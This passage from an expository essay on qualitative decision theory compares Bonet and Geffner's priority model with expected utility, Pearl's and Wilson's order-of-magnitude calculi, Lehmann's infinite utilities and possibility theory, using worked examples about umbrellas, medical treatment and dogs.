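We can use equation 11 to derive a condition under which Bonet and Geffner's model must agree with expected utility, though they don't give one. Suppose action A is better than action B under the model, and no two goals have the same priority. The deciding goal is the most important goal on which the two actions have different ranks. The actions tie on every higher-priority goal, and lower-priority goals don't affect the comparison.

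Let |U_x| be the size of goal x's utility without its sign, and let R_A(x) be the probability that x turns out the right way under A. Equation 11 then gives

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ_x |U_x| × [ R_A(x) − R_B(x) ]

This difference has three parts:

- On the deciding goal, suppose A's probability is higher by at least g. This contributes at least g times the deciding utility in A's favor.
- On each higher goal, suppose the two probabilities differ by at most t. In the worst case all these differences favor B, and they cost A t times the sum of the higher utilities.
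- On the lower goals, the model allows any difference at all. In the worst case B is certain to get every one of them right and A is certain to get every one wrong, which costs A the whole sum of the lower utilities.

A therefore has the higher expected utility if

g × (deciding utility) > t × (sum of higher utilities) + (sum of lower utilities)

where all the utilities are sizes without signs. If this holds between A and every other action, A is the best action under expected utility too.

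The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When it fails, A may still be better, because the differences on the other goals may be small or may favor A. But if g and t are all we know about the probabilities, no weaker condition guarantees that A is better, since the worst case is possible.

In the newspaper example, the condition gives the same threshold that we found directly. If rain is plausible, the deciding goal is staying dry, and g is p, the probability of rain. The two actions have the same chance of a newspaper, so t is 0 and the condition becomes 10p > 1. If rain is unlikely, the deciding goal is not carrying the umbrella, and g is 1. The actions differ by p in the chance of getting wet and don't differ in the chance of a newspaper. Using each goal's own difference instead of a common t, we get 1 > 10p.

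### What the lower goals require

If the actions have the same chance of achieving each higher goal, t is 0, and the deciding utility multiplied by g must exceed the sum of the lower utilities.

When every outcome is certain, g is 1, and the requirement is one psychologists already use. They call weights non-compensatory if each is larger than the sum of all the weights after it, because no combination of lesser advantages can then make up for losing a greater one. *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) gives the example of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, but such weights were rare in most of its 51 real datasets. *Fast, frugal and fit* (Martignon and Hoffrage, 2002) proved that with non-compensatory weights on yes-or-no attributes, a weighted sum ranks options exactly as a lexicographic comparison does. The utilities in the newspaper example meet this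 requirement, since 100 is more than 10 + 1 and 10 is more than 1.

Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, extended the result to attributes with more than two levels. They proved that a weighted sum reproduces the lexicographic order if and only if the smallest possible step on each attribute outweighs the largest possible change on all the less important attributes together.

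We can apply their theorem to the ranks in the 1996 model, which are −1, 0 and +1. The smallest step is 1 and the largest change is 2, so each weight must be more than twice the sum of the weights below it. For three goals, weights of 9, 3 and 1 meet this condition. With the ranks from the newspaper example when rain is plausible, going without the umbrella scores 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, going with it scores 9 + 3 − 1 = 11, and staying at home scores −9 + 3 + 1 = −5. These scores put the options in the same order as the model does.

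These scores are expected utilities, on a different scale, for a person who gives each goal a probability of 0, one half or 1 of being met. The 1996 model therefore agrees exactly with expected utility if every probability is one of these three values and each goal is at least three times as important as the next. The model in effect rounds any other probability to one of these values before it calculates.

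If two actions differ by less on the deciding goal, the goals' utilities must be further apart. Suppose the actions differ by g on the deciding goal, and each goal is f times as important as the next. All the lower goals together are worth less than 1/(f − 1) of the deciding goal, however many there are, so they can be ignored if f is at least 1 + 1/g. That is a factor of 2 when g is 1, about 4.3 when g is 0.3, and 11 when g is 0.1.

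### What the higher goals require

Spacing the utilities further apart keeps the lower goals from changing the best action, but it also makes small differences on the higher goals matter more. Suppose utilities fall tenfold with each level and g is 0.3. If the deciding goal is worth 1, the lower goals are worth at most 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on, or about 0.111 in total. That leaves 0.3 − 0.111 = 0.189 to cover differences on the higher goals. With one higher goal, worth 10, t must be below 0.0189. With two, worth 10 and 100, t must be below 0.189/110, or about 0.0017.

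When the model treats two actions as tied on a single higher goal, their chances of achieving it must be within 1.9 percentage points of each other. With two higher goals, the limit is 0.17 points. The table gives the limits for other ratios, again with g at 0.3 and any number of lower goals.

| Importance of each goal relative to the next | Limit with one higher goal | Limit with two higher goals |
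|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.0 points | 0.17 points |
| 10 times | 1.9 points | 0.17 points |
| 20 times | 1.2 points | 0.06 points |
| 100 times | 0.29 points | 0.003 points |

With one higher goal, the limit peaks at just under 2 points, at a ratio of about 8. At lower ratios the lower goals use up most of the margin, and at higher ratios a tiny difference on the higher goal is enough to reverse the choice.

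Such a reversal can easily happen in the newspaper example. Suppose the person has left her umbrella upstairs, and going back for it raises the chance that the newspaper sells out from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. The probability of rain is 30 per cent, and the utilities are again 100, −10 and −1. Leaving at once is worth 99 − 3 = 96, and going back for the umbrella is worth 96 − 1 = 95. But the model ranks going back higher, because it ignores the small difference in her chance of getting the newspaper and counts the benefit of staying dry.

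We could remove the problem by comparing exact probabilities and counting only equal ones as tied. Then t would always be 0, and for any set of actions, a large enough ratio between utilities would make strict priorities agree with expected utility. A similar result holds in linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) calls it well known that minimizing objectives in strict order of priority gives the same solutions as minimizing a weighted sum, if the ratio between successive weights is large enough.

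But under exact comparison, the lower goals almost never affect the choice, because two probabilities are rarely exactly equal. In *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when planning robot movements. Their planner generates trajectories at random, and two of them almost never have exactly the same cost on the most important measure, such as clearance from obstacles. Exact comparison would therefore make the planner ignore every other measure, such as path length.

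One approach to ranked objectives is to count costs as equal if they are within a set tolerance of the best one found. This works well with two objectives, because the tolerance adds only a limited error to the first cost, but with three, the error on the third cost has no limit. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and one plan has costs of 10, 5 and 1, while another has costs of 10.05, 2 and 100. Under strict priorities, the first plan wins because 10 is less than 10.05. With the tolerance, the plans tie on the first cost and the second plan wins on the second, however high its third cost is.

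Razzaq and colleagues also prove that no utility function can represent strict priorities over all possible combinations of continuous costs. But if the costs are whole numbers no greater than M, a weighted sum reproduces the order exactly when each cost's weight is M + 1 times the weight of the cost one priority level below. One unit of a higher-priority cost then outweighs any possible change in the lower-priority costs.

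### How small an unlikely probability must be

The condition also shows what Bonet and Geffner's two assumptions require when they apply together. To ignore unlikely scenarios is to treat a term in the sum as negligible beside another term with a much higher probability. For this to be safe with every pair of goals, it must be safe when the improbable term belongs to the most important goal and the probable one to the least important. The size of a term is a probability times a utility, so we need

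(higher probability) / (lower probability) ≫ (largest utility) / (smallest utility)

The ratio between the probabilities of plausible and unlikely outcomes must therefore be larger than the ratio between the highest and lowest utilities. In the newspaper example, utilities range from 1 to 100, so if plausible outcomes have probabilities of at least 10 per cent, unlikely ones must have probabilities well below 0.1 per cent.

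The other assumption, that important goals override minor ones, widens this range because each goal must be much more important than the next. Every extra priority level therefore multiplies the range. With five levels and tenfold steps, the most important goal is worth 10,000 times as much as the least important, and an outcome must have a probability well below one in 100,000 to count as unlikely. The two assumptions are consistent, but few of the everyday events that people call unlikely are that rare.

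The infinitesimal probabilities in Spohn's theorem would meet the requirement automatically, because an infinitesimal probability multiplied by any finite utility is still infinitesimal. With ordinary probabilities, we can only approximate this by choosing a very small number to raise to the power of each rank.

But the ranks can then match the results of probability theory trivially, by giving almost everything rank 0, as Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013) point out in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*. The same thing happens in the 1996 model. If "unlikely" means below 0.1 per cent and "likely" means above 99.9 per cent, nearly everything in daily life is plausible. Two actions can then tie on a goal even though their chances of achieving it differ by more than 99 percentage points. Moving the boundaries outwards makes it safer to ignore unlikely outcomes,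 but it makes ties between plausible ones less reliable.

### A treatment that will probably fail

The most serious errors occur when an unlikely outcome matters a great deal. In Bonet and Geffner's example of a fatal disease, let death have a utility of −1,000 and the side-effects of the treatment −10, and suppose the treatment works in 5 per cent of cases. Without it the patient is certain to die. The expected utilities are

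EU(treatment) = 0.95 × (−1,000) − 10 = −960

EU(no treatment) = −1,000

The patient should accept the treatment, because a 5 per cent chance of survival adds 50 to expected utility and the side-effects subtract only 10. But if 5 per cent counts as unlikely, both options have rank −1 on avoiding death, and refusing treatment comes out better because it avoids the side-effects.

Treatment is worthwhile at any cure rate above 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. Medical decision analysis uses the same arithmetic. In one formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues derive, the threshold for treatment is the harm of treatment, measured relative to the outcome it is meant to prevent, divided by the proportion of the risk that treatment removes. A patient should accept treatment if their risk without it exceeds this threshold. Here the harm is 0.01 and treatment removes 0.05 of the risk, so the threshold is 20 per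 cent, below the patient's 100 per cent risk of death. At a cure rate of 1 per cent, the threshold rises to 100 per cent and the patient is indifferent.

The lowest cure rate a patient would accept therefore shows how bad she thinks the side-effects are compared with death. *Treatment decisions in advanced ovarian cancer* reports that in a 1988 study, Slevin and colleagues asked 106 cancer patients about to start chemotherapy what chance of benefit would make intensive treatment worthwhile. Of these patients, 53 per cent would accept it for a 1 per cent chance of cure, and their answers had not changed significantly three months after chemotherapy. Only 20 per cent of the oncologists in Slevin's research would accept such a treatment, according to *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*.

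Other patients want much better odds. *Assessing patients' needs and preferences in the management of advanced colorectal cancer* describes a 1995 survey by Bremnes and colleagues in which patients under 40 would accept toxic chemotherapy for a 7 per cent chance of cure. Across all ages, men wanted a 25 per cent chance and women 50 per cent.

In the example, a patient who accepts a 1 per cent chance of a cure thinks the side-effects are at most a hundredth as bad as death. One who insists on 50 per cent thinks they are half as bad. Both consider death worse than the side-effects, so they have the same priorities, and under the 1996 model both should refuse if the chance of a cure is 5 per cent and accept if it is 20 per cent. Under expected utility, the first patient should accept in both cases and the second should refuse in both.

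### Unequal chances that count as equal

Errors can also occur when no probability is small. Suppose a newsagent across town has the newspaper with probability 0.7, but the person would need to carry her umbrella to stay dry on the way. Another newsagent next door has it with probability 0.3, and she can get there under cover. With the same utilities as before, going across town has an expected utility of 70 − 1 = 69, and going next door has an expected utility of 30.

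The 1996 model chooses the shop next door. Getting a newspaper is plausible at either shop, so both have rank 0 on the most important goal. She stays dry either way, so the choice depends on the umbrella. In terms of the condition, t is 0.4 and the newspaper is worth 100. Treating the shops as tied on the newspaper therefore gives up 40 units of expected utility to save the 1 unit that the umbrella is worth.

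Neither of Bonet and Geffner's assumptions justifies this tie. A probability of 0.3 isn't negligible beside 0.7, and both terms concern the same goal, so neither has priority. The model needs a further assumption, which Bonet and Geffner don't state, that all plausible chances of achieving the same goal are nearly equal. Some related methods are even coarser. Bonet and Geffner point out that the calculus in *An Order of Magnitude Calculus* (2013) and an earlier one by Judea Pearl don't rank a likely chance of achieving a single goal above a merely plausible one.

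Near the boundary between two classes, the 1996 model has the opposite problem and gives too much weight to a small difference. Suppose "likely" means above 95 per cent. A hat would keep our person dry with probability 0.94, and wearing it would not reduce her utility. An umbrella would keep her dry with probability 0.96. Staying dry is then plausible with the hat and likely with the umbrella, so the umbrella is the best choice under the model. But the extra 2 percentage points add only 0.2 to her expected utility, while carrying the umbrella reduces it by 1.

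Two probabilities can fall just on either side of any boundary, so the classes alone cannot guarantee a minimum value for g. The model is more reliable when the probabilities in a problem are well away from the boundaries and the plausible ones are close together.

### Many small hazards

A single choice can also involve many unlikely dangers. In the 1996 paper's example of the unfamiliar dog, it is reasonable to approach if the dog is unlikely to be aggressive and a bite would not be too serious. Now suppose that a shortcut leads through a yard with a hundred dogs, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being aggressive, independently of the others. If any dog is aggressive, the walker gets bitten. The probability of this is

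1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

In the 1996 model, getting bitten is still unlikely. Each dog's aggression has kappa rank 1. The least surprising way to get bitten is for just one dog to be aggressive, so the minimum rule also gives getting bitten rank 1. It would do so even with a thousand dogs. The shortcut and the long way round tie on avoiding a bite, and the model ranks the shortcut higher because it is quicker. If a bite has a utility of −1,000 and the time saved is worth 10, the shortcut has an expected utility of about −624, against 0 for the long way round.

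Dubois and Fargier (2012), in *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations*, state the principle behind this result as an axiom. For any three mutually exclusive events A, B and C, if A is more plausible than B and more plausible than C, then A must be more plausible than "B or C". They acknowledge that this looks counterintuitive in terms of probability, and prove that ordinary probabilities satisfy it only in very special cases.

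The main such case is a big-stepped probability distribution, in which each state is more probable than all the less probable states together, as with probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. This is the same pattern as non-compensatory weights, with probabilities in place of utilities. The yard isn't big-stepped, because its most probable state, in which every dog is friendly, has a probability of only 0.37, and the other states add up to 0.63. If each dog has a 1 per cent chance of biting, it takes 69 dogs to make a bite more likely than not.

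Small chances of failure can also accumulate along a chain of causes. Darwiche and Goldszmidt consider a chain of true-or-false variables in which each takes the same value as the one before it with probability 0.8. If we learn that the first is true, the second is true with probability 0.8, the fourth with probability about 0.61, and the eleventh with probability about 0.50, so learning the first variable gives us almost no information about the eleventh. When they translate the chain into kappa ranks, however, every variable is believed true, and the strength of belief never falls along the chain. This is because a single break is enough to make a later variable false, and the rank given by the minimum rule doesn't depend on how many places a break could occur.

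One remedy is to apply the classes to the total probability of a goal instead of to each fact. The walker could replace the hundred facts about individual dogs with a single fact, that at least one dog is aggressive, and class it as plausible. Under the model, she would then take the long way round. But she would have to add up the risks herself, outside the model. Even without assuming that the hazards are independent, she can add their separate probabilities to get an upper bound on the probability that at least one occurs. However, a few small risks can together exceed the limits we derived for t. With one higher goal and tenfold steps in utility, two independent hazards of 1 per cent each are enough, since the probability that at least one occurs is 1.99 per cent.

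### Testing how fragile a decision is

A decision can depend heavily on how the user classes a single fact, and Bonet and Geffner propose a test for this. They say a goal "justifies" preferring one action to another if the preferred action is better on that goal and the two tie on everything more important. The test is to make the smallest possible change to an input, such as moving a fact from unlikely to plausible, and see whether a goal of very different importance now justifies the choice. If so, they advise reconsidering the decision.

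In the treatment example, when the treatment is unlikely to work, the model's best choice is to do nothing, because that avoids side-effects. If we move success up one class, to plausible, the best choice is to treat, because that could prevent death. Since moving success by one class changes both the decision and the reason for it, the classification needs care.

The test also gives a warning in the other two cases. If we class the newspaper being in stock next door as unlikely instead of plausible, the deciding goal changes from not carrying an umbrella to getting the newspaper. If we class any one of the hundred dogs as plausibly aggressive, the deciding goal changes from saving time to not getting bitten.

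However, the test gives the same warnings when the model's choice is correct. If the treatment worked in only 0.1 per cent of cases, the patient should refuse it, because accepting it would be worth −1,009 and doing nothing would be worth −1,000. The test would still warn that the decision depends on whether success is unlikely or plausible. It would also warn about a yard with a single dog that has a one-in-a-million chance of being aggressive. The test uses only classes and priorities, so it can't measure how close a probability is to the point where the best action changes.

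The test can also miss an error if it changes only one fact at a time. Suppose a heater leak is fatal if the gas alarm has failed, and the leak and the failure are independent, each with a probability of 5 per cent. Checking the alarm would remove the danger but reduce utility by 1. If death again has a utility of −1,000, skipping the check reduces expected utility by 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 2.5, so it is better to check. Under the 1996 model, the best choice is to skip the check, because death requires two unlikely events and so has kappa rank 2. Reclassifying either event alone as plausible lowers this rank only to 1, which still counts as unlikely. The choice and the goal that justifies it stay the same, so the test does not detect the error.

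Bonet and Geffner acknowledge that their model can detect such tradeoffs but can't resolve them, and say there may often be no reasonable way to do so. In the treatment example, though, we can resolve the tradeoff if we also know the lowest chance of a cure for which the patient would accept the side-effects. If that chance is 1 per cent, she should accept a treatment that works in 5 per cent of cases, and if it is 7 per cent, she should refuse it.

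## Other calculations by order of magnitude

Bonet and Geffner's model ignores an unlikely outcome however much is at stake. Three years earlier, the computer scientist Judea Pearl had proposed a rough calculation in which high stakes can make up for a low probability. In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, a 1993 conference paper later put online, Pearl (2013) explains advice of the form "if it is cloudy, you ought to take an umbrella" as a claim that, once you know it is cloudy, taking an umbrella has a much higher expected utility than not taking one. To check such claims without exact figures, Pearl needed a way to calculate expected utility from orders of magnitude.

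### Adding exponents

Pearl uses kappa ranks for probabilities, so a situation of rank k has a probability of about ε^k, where ε is a small number. Utilities have ranks too, but these are powers of 1/ε, which is a large number. A utility rank of +i means a gain of about 1/ε^i, a rank of −i means a loss of that size, and 0 means anything bearable. An outcome with kappa rank k and utility rank i therefore contributes

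ε^k × 1/ε^i = 1/ε^(i − k)

to expected utility, so each unit of surprise cancels one unit of utility rank. In a sum of such powers the largest dwarfs the rest. Pearl therefore needs only two numbers for each action. One is n⁺, the largest value of i − k among its good outcomes, and the other is n⁻, the largest among its bad outcomes, ignoring their minus signs. If no value is above 0, the number is 0.

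Suppose our person cycles to the newsagent and has to decide whether to wear a helmet. A serious head injury is unlikely, and the helmet would prevent it, but the helmet is certain to be uncomfortable.

| Choice | Bad outcome | Kappa rank | Utility rank | Rank of expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No helmet | Head injury | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Helmet | Discomfort | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If ε is 1/100, the injury has a probability of about 1 per cent and a utility of about −1,000,000, so its expected utility is about −10,000. The discomfort has a utility of −100, so she should wear the helmet. In the 1996 model she would leave it at home, because an injury is unlikely either way. The two options therefore tie on avoiding injury, and she chooses by the lesser goal of comfort.

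Under Pearl's method, caution isn't always the better choice. If the injury had kappa rank 3 (a probability of about one in a million), its contribution would fall to rank 0, and she would do better without the helmet.

In Pearl's own example, being caught in the rain without an umbrella has utility rank −1 and everything else has rank 0. When the sky is cloudy, rain is a serious possibility, so taking an umbrella has rank 0 and leaving it to chance has rank −1. The resulting advice to take an umbrella is correct. But the same calculation also implies that someone without an umbrella on a cloudy day should stop the rain, which is useless advice because no one can do it. Pearl addresses this by using a separate causal model to record what a person can control.

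### Wilson's correction

For an action with both good and bad outcomes, Pearl's formula gives the rank n⁺ − n⁻. Nic Wilson pointed out in *An Order of Magnitude Calculus* (1995) that this can be badly wrong. In Wilson's example, two plausible outcomes have utility ranks +4 and −3, so expected utility is of the order of 1/ε⁴ − 1/ε³. The second term is tiny beside the first, so the rank should be 4, but Pearl's formula gives 4 − 3 = 1. If ε is 1/100 and the odds are even, the gamble is worth ½ × 100,000,000 − ½ × 1,000,000 = 49,500,000, whereas a rank of 1 means about 100. Pearl's formula would therefore rank a sure gain of about 10,000 (rank 2) above this gamble.

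The correction is to take the larger of n⁺ and n⁻ and give it the matching sign. Wilson thinks this is probably what Pearl intended. The correction makes no difference in the helmet example, where neither option has a good outcome.

If n⁺ and n⁻ are equal and above 0, the ranks alone don't determine the sum. A gain of 1/ε² and a loss of 2/ε² add up to a loss of 1/ε², but if the loss is also 1/ε², the sum is zero. Pearl labels all such cases "ambiguous". Pearl suggests that a cautious person could rank them as low as the disaster they might bring, though other attitudes are legitimate.

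Wilson's calculus keeps more information than Pearl's method because it records the largest size that an ambiguous sum can have. Suppose a gamble has plausible outcomes of ranks +2 and −2, and the alternative is a certain loss of rank −5. Pearl's method cannot compare the two because it rates the gamble only as "ambiguous". In Wilson's calculus the gamble is better, because its worst plausible loss is of the order of 1/ε², or about 10,000, while the certain loss is of the order of 1/ε⁵, or about 10 billion.

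Wilson proves that this way of comparing options is sound and complete. That is, it ranks one option strictly above another if and only if the first has higher expected utility under every assignment of probabilities and utilities that fits the ranks.

The theorem treats ε as infinitesimal. With ordinary numbers, a preference is guaranteed only when ε is small enough. For example, a loss of 50/ε ranks as smaller than a loss of 1/ε². This is correct if ε is 1/100, since the losses are 5,000 and 10,000, but wrong if ε is 1/10, since they are 500 and 100.

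### The dispute over a common scale

Bonet and Geffner object that Pearl and Wilson demand too much of the user. Because the exponents combine, a likely outcome of utility rank 1 is exactly as good as an unlikely outcome of utility rank 2. The user must therefore measure utility in the same steps as surprise.

Wilson describes how a person could do this in principle. The person thinks of a very improbable event and calls its probability ε. A prize has utility rank 1 if a chance of about ε of winning it would just make up for an almost certain loss of one unit of utility. Making this comparison is a lot to ask of someone facing an everyday decision.

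But the helmet decision depends on how much worse the injury is than the discomfort. If the injury had utility rank −2 instead of −3, the two options would tie at −1.

Bonet and Geffner's other complaint is that the rival method cannot rank a likely success above a merely plausible one. Suppose success has utility rank 1 and failure has rank 0. Success has kappa rank 0 whether it is likely or only plausible, so both options have an expected rank of 1. With ε at 1/100, a 99 per cent chance of success is worth about 99 and a 50 per cent chance about 50, which are of the same order of magnitude. Changing the rank of failure to −1 doesn't help, because the plausible success is then ambiguous. The 1996 model correctly ranks the likely success higher.

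The calculus misses this preference, even though it is complete, because Wilson's theorem allows success to have a different utility in each option, as long as both utilities are of the same order. For example, an even chance of a success worth 300 is better than a near-certain success worth 100. When both options aim at the same goal, its utility must be the same in both, but the calculus cannot use this fact.

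A common scale can avoid the problem. Giang and Shenoy follow von Neumann and Morgenstern in comparing each outcome with a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, but they describe the gamble with kappa ranks. An outcome's utility is a pair (a, b), where a is the surprise of the best outcome in the equivalent gamble and b is the surprise of the worst. At least one of the two is always 0, and a higher b − a is better. A likely success, such as (0, 1), is better than a plausible one, (0, 0), which is better than an unlikely one, (1, 0). To value an action, we add each outcome's surprise to both of its numbers and take the smallest total in each position.

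Giang and Shenoy's own example is a homeowner in an earthquake zone where no one has reliable probabilities. She gives each intensity from 0 to 12 a degree of surprise and a pair that reflects the damage it would do. The calculation gives (1, 0), which lies between her pairs for intensity 3, (0, 0), and intensity 4, (2, 0). Giang and Shenoy conclude that her house should be able to survive intensity 4. If she considered only the worst case, she would have to build for intensity 12.

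The same method gives the right answer for the patient whose treatment will probably fail. The best outcome is recovery without side-effects, and the worst is death with them. Suppose recovery with side-effects is worth (0, 2) to her. Its surprise under treatment is 1, and adding this to both numbers gives (1, 3). Death with side-effects is worth (∞, 0) and has surprise 0, so it stays at (∞, 0). Taking the smaller number in each position makes treatment worth (1, 0). If death without side-effects is worth (3, 0) to her, she should accept the treatment, because −1 is higher than −3. The 3 reflects the lowest chance of a cure she would accept.

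Pearl's and Wilson's methods don't settle the patient's choice if we count death as a loss. Death is plausible with or without treatment, so both options have the same rank. If we instead count survival as a gain of rank 3 and the side effects as a loss of rank −1, treatment has rank 3 − 1 = 2 under Wilson's correction, and doing nothing has rank 0. In ordinary expected utility theory, the choice of zero point doesn't affect which option is better. All three methods use the minimum rule, so they share its problem with many small dangers.

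### Infinite differences in utility

It is also possible to keep ordinary probabilities and let only the utilities differ enormously. Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. Each gamble still has an expected utility, but Lehmann compares gambles by relative difference. If x and y are positive, x counts as larger than y only if

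(x − y) / x ≥ r for some ordinary positive number r.

If the relative difference is infinitesimal, the two are equally good.

Suppose a lottery ticket offers some chance p of a week in Hawaii. Another ticket offers the same chance, plus a free magazine for losers. By the independence axiom, the ticket with the magazine is better. Lehmann thinks that a buyer who has only the big prize in mind could reasonably be indifferent. If the trip has utility H and the magazine m, the relative difference between the tickets is

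(1 − p)m / [pH + (1 − p)m]

which is infinitesimal if H is infinitely larger than m. The same buyer would still take a free magazine over nothing, because then the relative difference is m/m = 1.

Lehmann adds a ticket that offers Paris instead of Hawaii. After long thought, the buyer decides that the two trips are equally good. Under expected utility, adding the magazine to one ticket would settle the choice, and Lehmann finds it unreasonable for something so minor to outweigh such careful deliberation. The 1996 model gives the same result as expected utility, because the trip is plausible with every ticket and so the lesser goal of getting a magazine breaks the tie.

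In Lehmann's other example, a patient will die within weeks without an operation that will either give him a long and happy life or kill him at once. By the continuity axiom, there is some chance of success at which he would be indifferent between having the operation and refusing it. Lehmann argues that it isn't irrational to prefer surgery at any chance above zero. We can represent this preference by making a long life infinitely better than a few more weeks, because any ordinary fraction of an infinite utility is still infinite. Pascal's wager has the same structure, with eternal bliss weighed against the burdens of a life of belief. If success is unlikely, the 1996 model implies the opposite choice, because surgery then has no advantage on the goal of a long life and would probably deprive him of his last weeks.

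Infinite ratios are an extreme assumption. They don't fit the cancer patients described earlier who would accept toxic chemotherapy only for a substantial chance of a cure.

Lehmann weakens both independence and continuity, using the idea that one prize can override another. Prize r overrides prize p if r is so much better that, in any gamble between them, the person wouldn't mind getting something worse than p when she fails to win r. The trip to Hawaii overrides the magazine in this sense. The weaker axioms are:

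- Independence: if p is better than q, mixing each of them with r in the same proportions leaves p's mixture better, unless r overrides p.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is better than q. Some gamble between them is also worse than q, unless p overrides q.

The patient who accepts surgery at any odds violates only the last part of the original continuity axiom, because no gamble with a chance of a long life is worse for him than waiting. Lehmann proves that, for gambles built from a finite set of basic ones, preferences satisfy the weaker axioms exactly when a utility function of this kind represents them. His theory reduces to ordinary expected utility if no utility is infinitely larger than another. Theories with lexicographic utilities instead keep the full independence axiom and give up continuity.

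As with Pearl's ranks, the choice of zero point affects preferences. If we add the utility of a trip to Hawaii to every outcome, the buyer no longer prefers a free magazine to nothing, because the relative difference between the two is now infinitesimal.

### Possibility theory

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, computer scientists in Toulouse, do without addition and multiplication altogether. In possibility theory, each situation s has a degree of possibility π(s) between 0 and 1, and at least one situation has degree 1. An event is as possible as its most possible situation. Utilities u(s) lie on the same scale. Dubois and Prade propose two criteria for valuing an action:

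pessimistic value = the minimum over s of max(1 − π(s), u(s))

optimistic value = the maximum over s of min(π(s), u(s))

An action has a high pessimistic value if all its bad outcomes are nearly impossible, and a high optimistic value if at least one good outcome is quite possible. Weng (2012), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, notes that the formulas for such values closely resemble expected utility, with minimums in place of products and maximums in place of sums. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, describe the result as a median, whereas expected utility is an average. *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* derives both criteria from conditions on a person's choices and requires only ordered scales.

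Suppose a dry morning has possibility 1 and a wet morning has possibility 0.6. Staying dry with free hands is worth 1, getting wet is worth 0.3, and carrying the umbrella is worth 0.8 in any weather. Without the umbrella, the pessimistic value is the smaller of max(0, 1) and max(0.4, 0.3), which is 0.4. With the umbrella, the pessimistic value is 0.8, so a pessimist takes the umbrella. The optimistic values are 1 without the umbrella and 0.8 with it, so an optimist leaves it at home.

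Bonet and Geffner's objection to a common scale applies here too, because both formulas compare possibilities directly with utilities. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 2013) shows that changing the utilities can reverse a preference between acts even when the order of the outcomes stays the same. In its example, one situation has possibility 1 and another 0.5. A bold act gives the best of four outcomes in the more possible situation and the worst in the other. A moderate act gives the second-best and third-best, respectively. If the four utilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the pessimistic value is 0.4 for the bold act and 0.3 for the moderate one. If they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the values are 0.6 and 0.7.

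We can compare two acts without a common scale by asking how plausible it is that each does at least as well as the other. But with ordinary probabilities, this rule can produce a cycle of preferences. Fargier and Perny take three equally likely situations and three acts that give the same three outcomes in rotated order. The first act beats the second in two of the three situations, the second beats the third in two, and the third beats the first in two.

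One axiom of the pessimistic criterion also has the odd implication that more precise information about an outcome never makes an option worse, even when the information is bad. Giang and Shenoy point out that a certain loss of $1,000 is then at least as good as a gamble in which losing $1,000 and winning $1,000,000 are equally possible. They later rebuilt their scale of pairs with possibilities instead of kappa ranks, in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (2013). On that scale the gamble is better than the certain loss, and they prove that the pessimistic and optimistic theories are both special cases of their own.

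### How one outcome can hide the rest

Under each of Dubois and Prade's criteria, an option's value comes from a single situation, so differences between options in other situations may not affect the comparison. Suppose sun, cloud and rain all have possibility 1, and someone is choosing between a picnic and a swim.

| Option | Sun | Cloud | Rain | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
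| Picnic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Swim | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The picnic is never worse than the swim and is better under cloud, but both criteria rank them equally. Expected utility ranks the picnic higher if cloud has any nonzero probability. *Qualitative decision under uncertainty* identifies this violation of strict Pareto dominance in both the possibilistic criteria and order-of-magnitude versions of expected utility. Bonet and Geffner's complaint about likely and plausible success concerns an instance of this violation, since an option can succeed in every situation where another does, and in others too, and still have the same rank. Their own model has the same flaw. If two shops may each have the newspaper and may both have sold out, visiting both ties with visiting one on the goal of getting a newspaper.

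*Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty* (Fargier and Sabbadin, 2003), an earlier conference version of the same work, removes the flaw by generalizing two orderings called leximin and leximax. Leximin lists each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the lists one position at a time. The picnic's list is 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and the swim's is 0.2, 0.3, 0.9. They tie on the worst outcome, and the picnic wins on the next. Leximax does the same starting from the best outcome. Fargier and Sabbadin prove that their refined criteria are special kinds of expected utility.

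### Steeply spaced numbers

The picnic example shows how an expected utility can reproduce leximin. Let the utilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 become losses of 1, 10 and 100. There are only three situations, so smaller losses can never add up to a larger one. If each kind of weather has a probability of 1/3, the expected loss is (1 + 1 + 100)/3 = 34 for the picnic and (1 + 10 + 100)/3 = 37 for the swim, so the picnic is better, as it is under leximin.

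When some situations are more possible than others, the probabilities must also be steeply spaced, and the steps must grow. Take the optimistic criterion with three situations, and suppose possibility and utility share a scale of four levels: top, high, low and zero. We assign these levels the numbers 1, h, l and 0, and want to choose h and l so that multiplying and adding the numbers never contradicts the criterion.

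A high prize in a situation of high possibility has an optimistic value of "high", because the criterion takes the smaller of the two levels. In the expected utility calculation it contributes h × h. It must outweigh any option whose optimistic value is only "low". Such an option can contribute at most 1 × l in each of the three situations, so we need

h² > 3l

By the same reasoning, a top prize in a fully possible situation must outweigh three contributions of h, so 1 > 3h. The numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.001 meet both conditions, since 0.01 is more than 0.003. Each number must be smaller than the square of the one above it, so two further levels could be 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹⁵. Dividing the possibility numbers by their sum turns them into probabilities without changing the ranking of the options. The pessimistic criterion works in the same way, with losses in place of gains.

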